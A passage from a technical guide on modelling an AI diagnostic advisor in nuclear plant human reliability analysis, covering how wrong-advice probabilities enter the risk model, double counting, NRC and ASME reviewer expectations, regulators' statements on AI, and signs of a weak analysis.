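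Some conditions should change only one of the two. Practice in rejecting wrong diagnoses should mainly lower hW. If it halved hW, the HEP would fall from 0.0080 to 0.0050. Bye suggests a similar approach, which he calls a wild idea, in which a language model would give operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them active. This would leave the real w unchanged in simulator training but raise it in live operation. If a tenth of the advice in a real rupture were deliberately wrong, hW would have to fall below about 0.08 for the crew to do better than without the advisor.

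A second hybrid keeps one event in the PRA and calculates its HEP as a weighted average. The NRC gives an example with nuisance alarms and extra failures. If many occur in half of all accidents, and the HEP is P₀ without them and P₁ with them, the mean is 0.5P₀ + 0.5P₁. Replacing the weights with 1 − w and w gives the four-path formula. The NRC considers it best to put such random conditions in the PRA but accepts that this is often impractical. For an advisor, the average is adequate if nothing else in the model shares the advisor's errors. An analyst can cite this precedent if a reviewer suggests the formula was invented for AI.

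#### Counting each fact once

Hybrids make it easier to count one effect twice, because the same fact can seem to belong in several parts of the model. The analyst can prevent this by listing each fact with the one part where it enters.

| Fact | Where it enters | Where it should not enter again |
|---|---|---|
| The display names the accident clearly | hR | A "good" rating on the combined HEP |
| The diagnosis can be wrong | w | A "misleading" rating on the combined HEP |
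| Crews compare the display with the water levels | hW | A separate recovery credit |
| The pressure sensor has failed | The sensor event, with its own w and hW | An average w that already includes failed sensors |
| The crew still believes the wrong diagnosis during the cooldown | The shared "advice wrong" event | A higher dependence level for the same reason |

The analyst should not apply SPAR-H's "misleading" rating, which has a multiplier of 50, to an hW of 0.3 that already describes crews with a wrong display. This mistake causes the largest error. Even with the correction formula, it raises hW to 0.96 and the HEP to 0.021, more than two and a half times the right answer. Applying a "good" rating to an hR that already includes the display's benefit lowers the HEP by only 12%.

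Simulator results need the same care. If the plant measured hW with crews under realistic stress, the value already includes the effect of stress. The analyst should adjust it only for differences between the simulator runs and the accident in the PRA.

### What reviewers ask for

NUREG-1792 is the most direct guide to a reviewer's questions, though the NRC presents it as a reference and does not require analysts to meet every practice in it. It dates from 2005 and says nothing specific about AI advice. Its practices support the PRA standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose 2002 edition and 2003 addenda cover human actions during an accident under four headings. For an advisor, they lead to the following questions:

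| Requirement in the standard | Question for an interface condition | Question for a separate event |
|---|---|---|
| Define each failure event by its effect on the plant | Where does isolating the intact generator appear? | Do different wrong diagnoses have different effects? |
| Quantify HEPs with a consistent process | Why this rating and not the next one? | Do w, hR and hW refer to the same display and scenario? |
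| Credit recovery only if it is plausible and feasible | Does the rating assume that crews catch wrong advice? | What cue reveals the error, and is there time to use it? |
| Document the analysis | Could another analyst reach the same rating? | Could another analyst recalculate each input? |

ASME (2024) has since issued a newer edition, so the analyst should cite the requirements from the edition that applies to the submission.

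Recovery deserves the most attention. The NRC lists conditions for crediting a recovery action, including clear and timely cues, enough staff, a procedure and training. It also warns that people find it hard to abandon their first interpretation. At Three Mile Island, a path through a relief valve stayed open for a long time despite new cues and the arrival of different personnel. An analyst who assumes that half of all misled crews recover from a wrong diagnosis should be able to name a cue, from a source other than the advisor, that would change the crews' minds.

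Reviewers also check whether the numbers are reasonable. The NRC suggests HEPs of 0.001 to 0.0001 for simple, familiar actions with clear cues and plenty of time, and considers 0.5 or even 1 plausible for a confusing scenario that crews rarely practise and that only an aggressive crew would resolve in time. Compared with these values, an hR of 0.002 is slightly cautious, but an hW of 0.3 may be optimistic. If hW were 0.5, the HEP would be 0.012 and the advisor would no longer help.

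One of the NRC's checks on dependence would miss the problem in the running case. The NRC suggests that the combined probability of all the human failures in an accident sequence should not be below about 0.00001. Multiplying the HEPs for isolation and cooldown as if they were independent gives 0.000063, which passes, although the shared advice makes the correct value 0.0018. The NRC's ranges for conditional HEPs work better if the analyst recognises the link. Low to moderate dependence would give the second action an HEP of 0.024 to 0.08, and high dependence would give 0.1 to 0.5, which includes the correct value of 0.227.

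The NRC's guidance on errors of commission applies closely to the advisor. After a plant change, the NRC wants analysts to look for harmful actions that operators might take based on one indication they cannot independently verify. It points out that several indications can depend on the same faulty input, as a diagnosis display and a pressure gauge fed by one transmitter would.

A separate event may receive more scrutiny than an interface rating, since the NRC's current guide on PRA acceptability for light-water reactors says that staff may review an application in more depth if it uses novel methods. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, accepted standards and peer review let staff concentrate on a PRA's key assumptions and on peer reviewers' concerns. If an analyst chooses the more familiar rating and it hides an assumption about w, staff cannot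 concentrate on that assumption, and the analyst will be in a weaker position if they find it later. Presenting w and hW as key assumptions from the start avoids this.

The relevant guide for non-light-water reactors is the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026). The NRC announced a revised trial version in August 2026.

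### Regulators' statements on AI

Regulators have so far said more about principles than about acceptable values for w. In September 2024 the NRC issued a joint paper of principles with the Canadian and British regulators. A month later it published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, in which it found the framework generally sufficient, with some areas that may need clarification. An official quoted in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) called the regulations fairly flexible but said that verifying explainability and interpretability was "a little more nuanced". The NRC published an AI strategic plan in September 2025 and held a public workshop in September 2026 on regulatory and technical considerations for the nuclear sector.

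An analyst can therefore expect questions about explainability. Drawing on research by Skraaning and Jamieson, Bye distinguishes seeing into a system, which means understanding its inner workings, from seeing through it, which means understanding the reasons for its conclusions. He does not expect the first from AI but thinks the second may be achievable. A display that lists "water level rising in generator B, radiation in its steam line" beside the diagnosis gives the crew something to check. This could lower hW, though a convincing explanation of a wrong diagnosis could raise it. The analyst still has to estimate w with either kind of explanation.

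The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that participants in a Nuclear Energy Agency project thought knowledge of human decision-making in operations could be a basis for setting expectations of AI. They also proposed technical guidance on topics such as uncertainty and validation. In the running case, this might mean requiring the advisor to be wrong no more often than an unaided crew fails, so w = 0.01. The HEP would then be 0.005, half the unaided value. But if crews followed wrong advice so readily that hW was 0.9, the HEP would be 0.011, slightly above the unaided value. The requirement would therefore also have to cover how the crew responds to the advice.

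The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026) calls for careful testing of AI in nuclear facilities to ensure that operators can use and oversee it effectively. The society is also drafting a standard for testing people and AI together. As a professional body, it has no regulatory power, but the standard could give plants a recognised way to collect hR and hW. An article in Nuclear Engineering International identifies gaps in existing regulatory guides, including periodic testing and monitoring, and suggests that AI systems may need additional tests before operation. Analysts could use periodic tests to update w.

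### Signs of a weak analysis

These signs should prompt a reviewer to look further:

- The list of human failure events is the same as before the plant installed the advisor. The NRC advises analysts to revisit an existing PRA's assumptions after a plant change, and here the crew may have a new way to isolate the wrong generator.
- The value of w comes from a vendor's overall accuracy, with no scenario, number of independent trials or software version.
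- The HEP after wrong advice is close to the unaided HEP, with no evidence that crews reject wrong diagnoses.
- The analysis credits operators with checking the advice, but nobody has identified the instrument they would use, whether it shares a sensor with the advisor, or how long the check takes.
- Nobody on the team talked to operators about what they would do if the display disagreed with their instruments. The NRC recommends such talk-throughs, along with simulator observations and a team drawn from several disciplines.
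- The same display improves the ratings for interface, complexity and training.
- The HEP has a wide range, but the PRA uses the central estimate as the mean.
- The combined HEP for isolation and cooldown is the product of the two, and the only justification is that it is above the NRC's suggested minimum.
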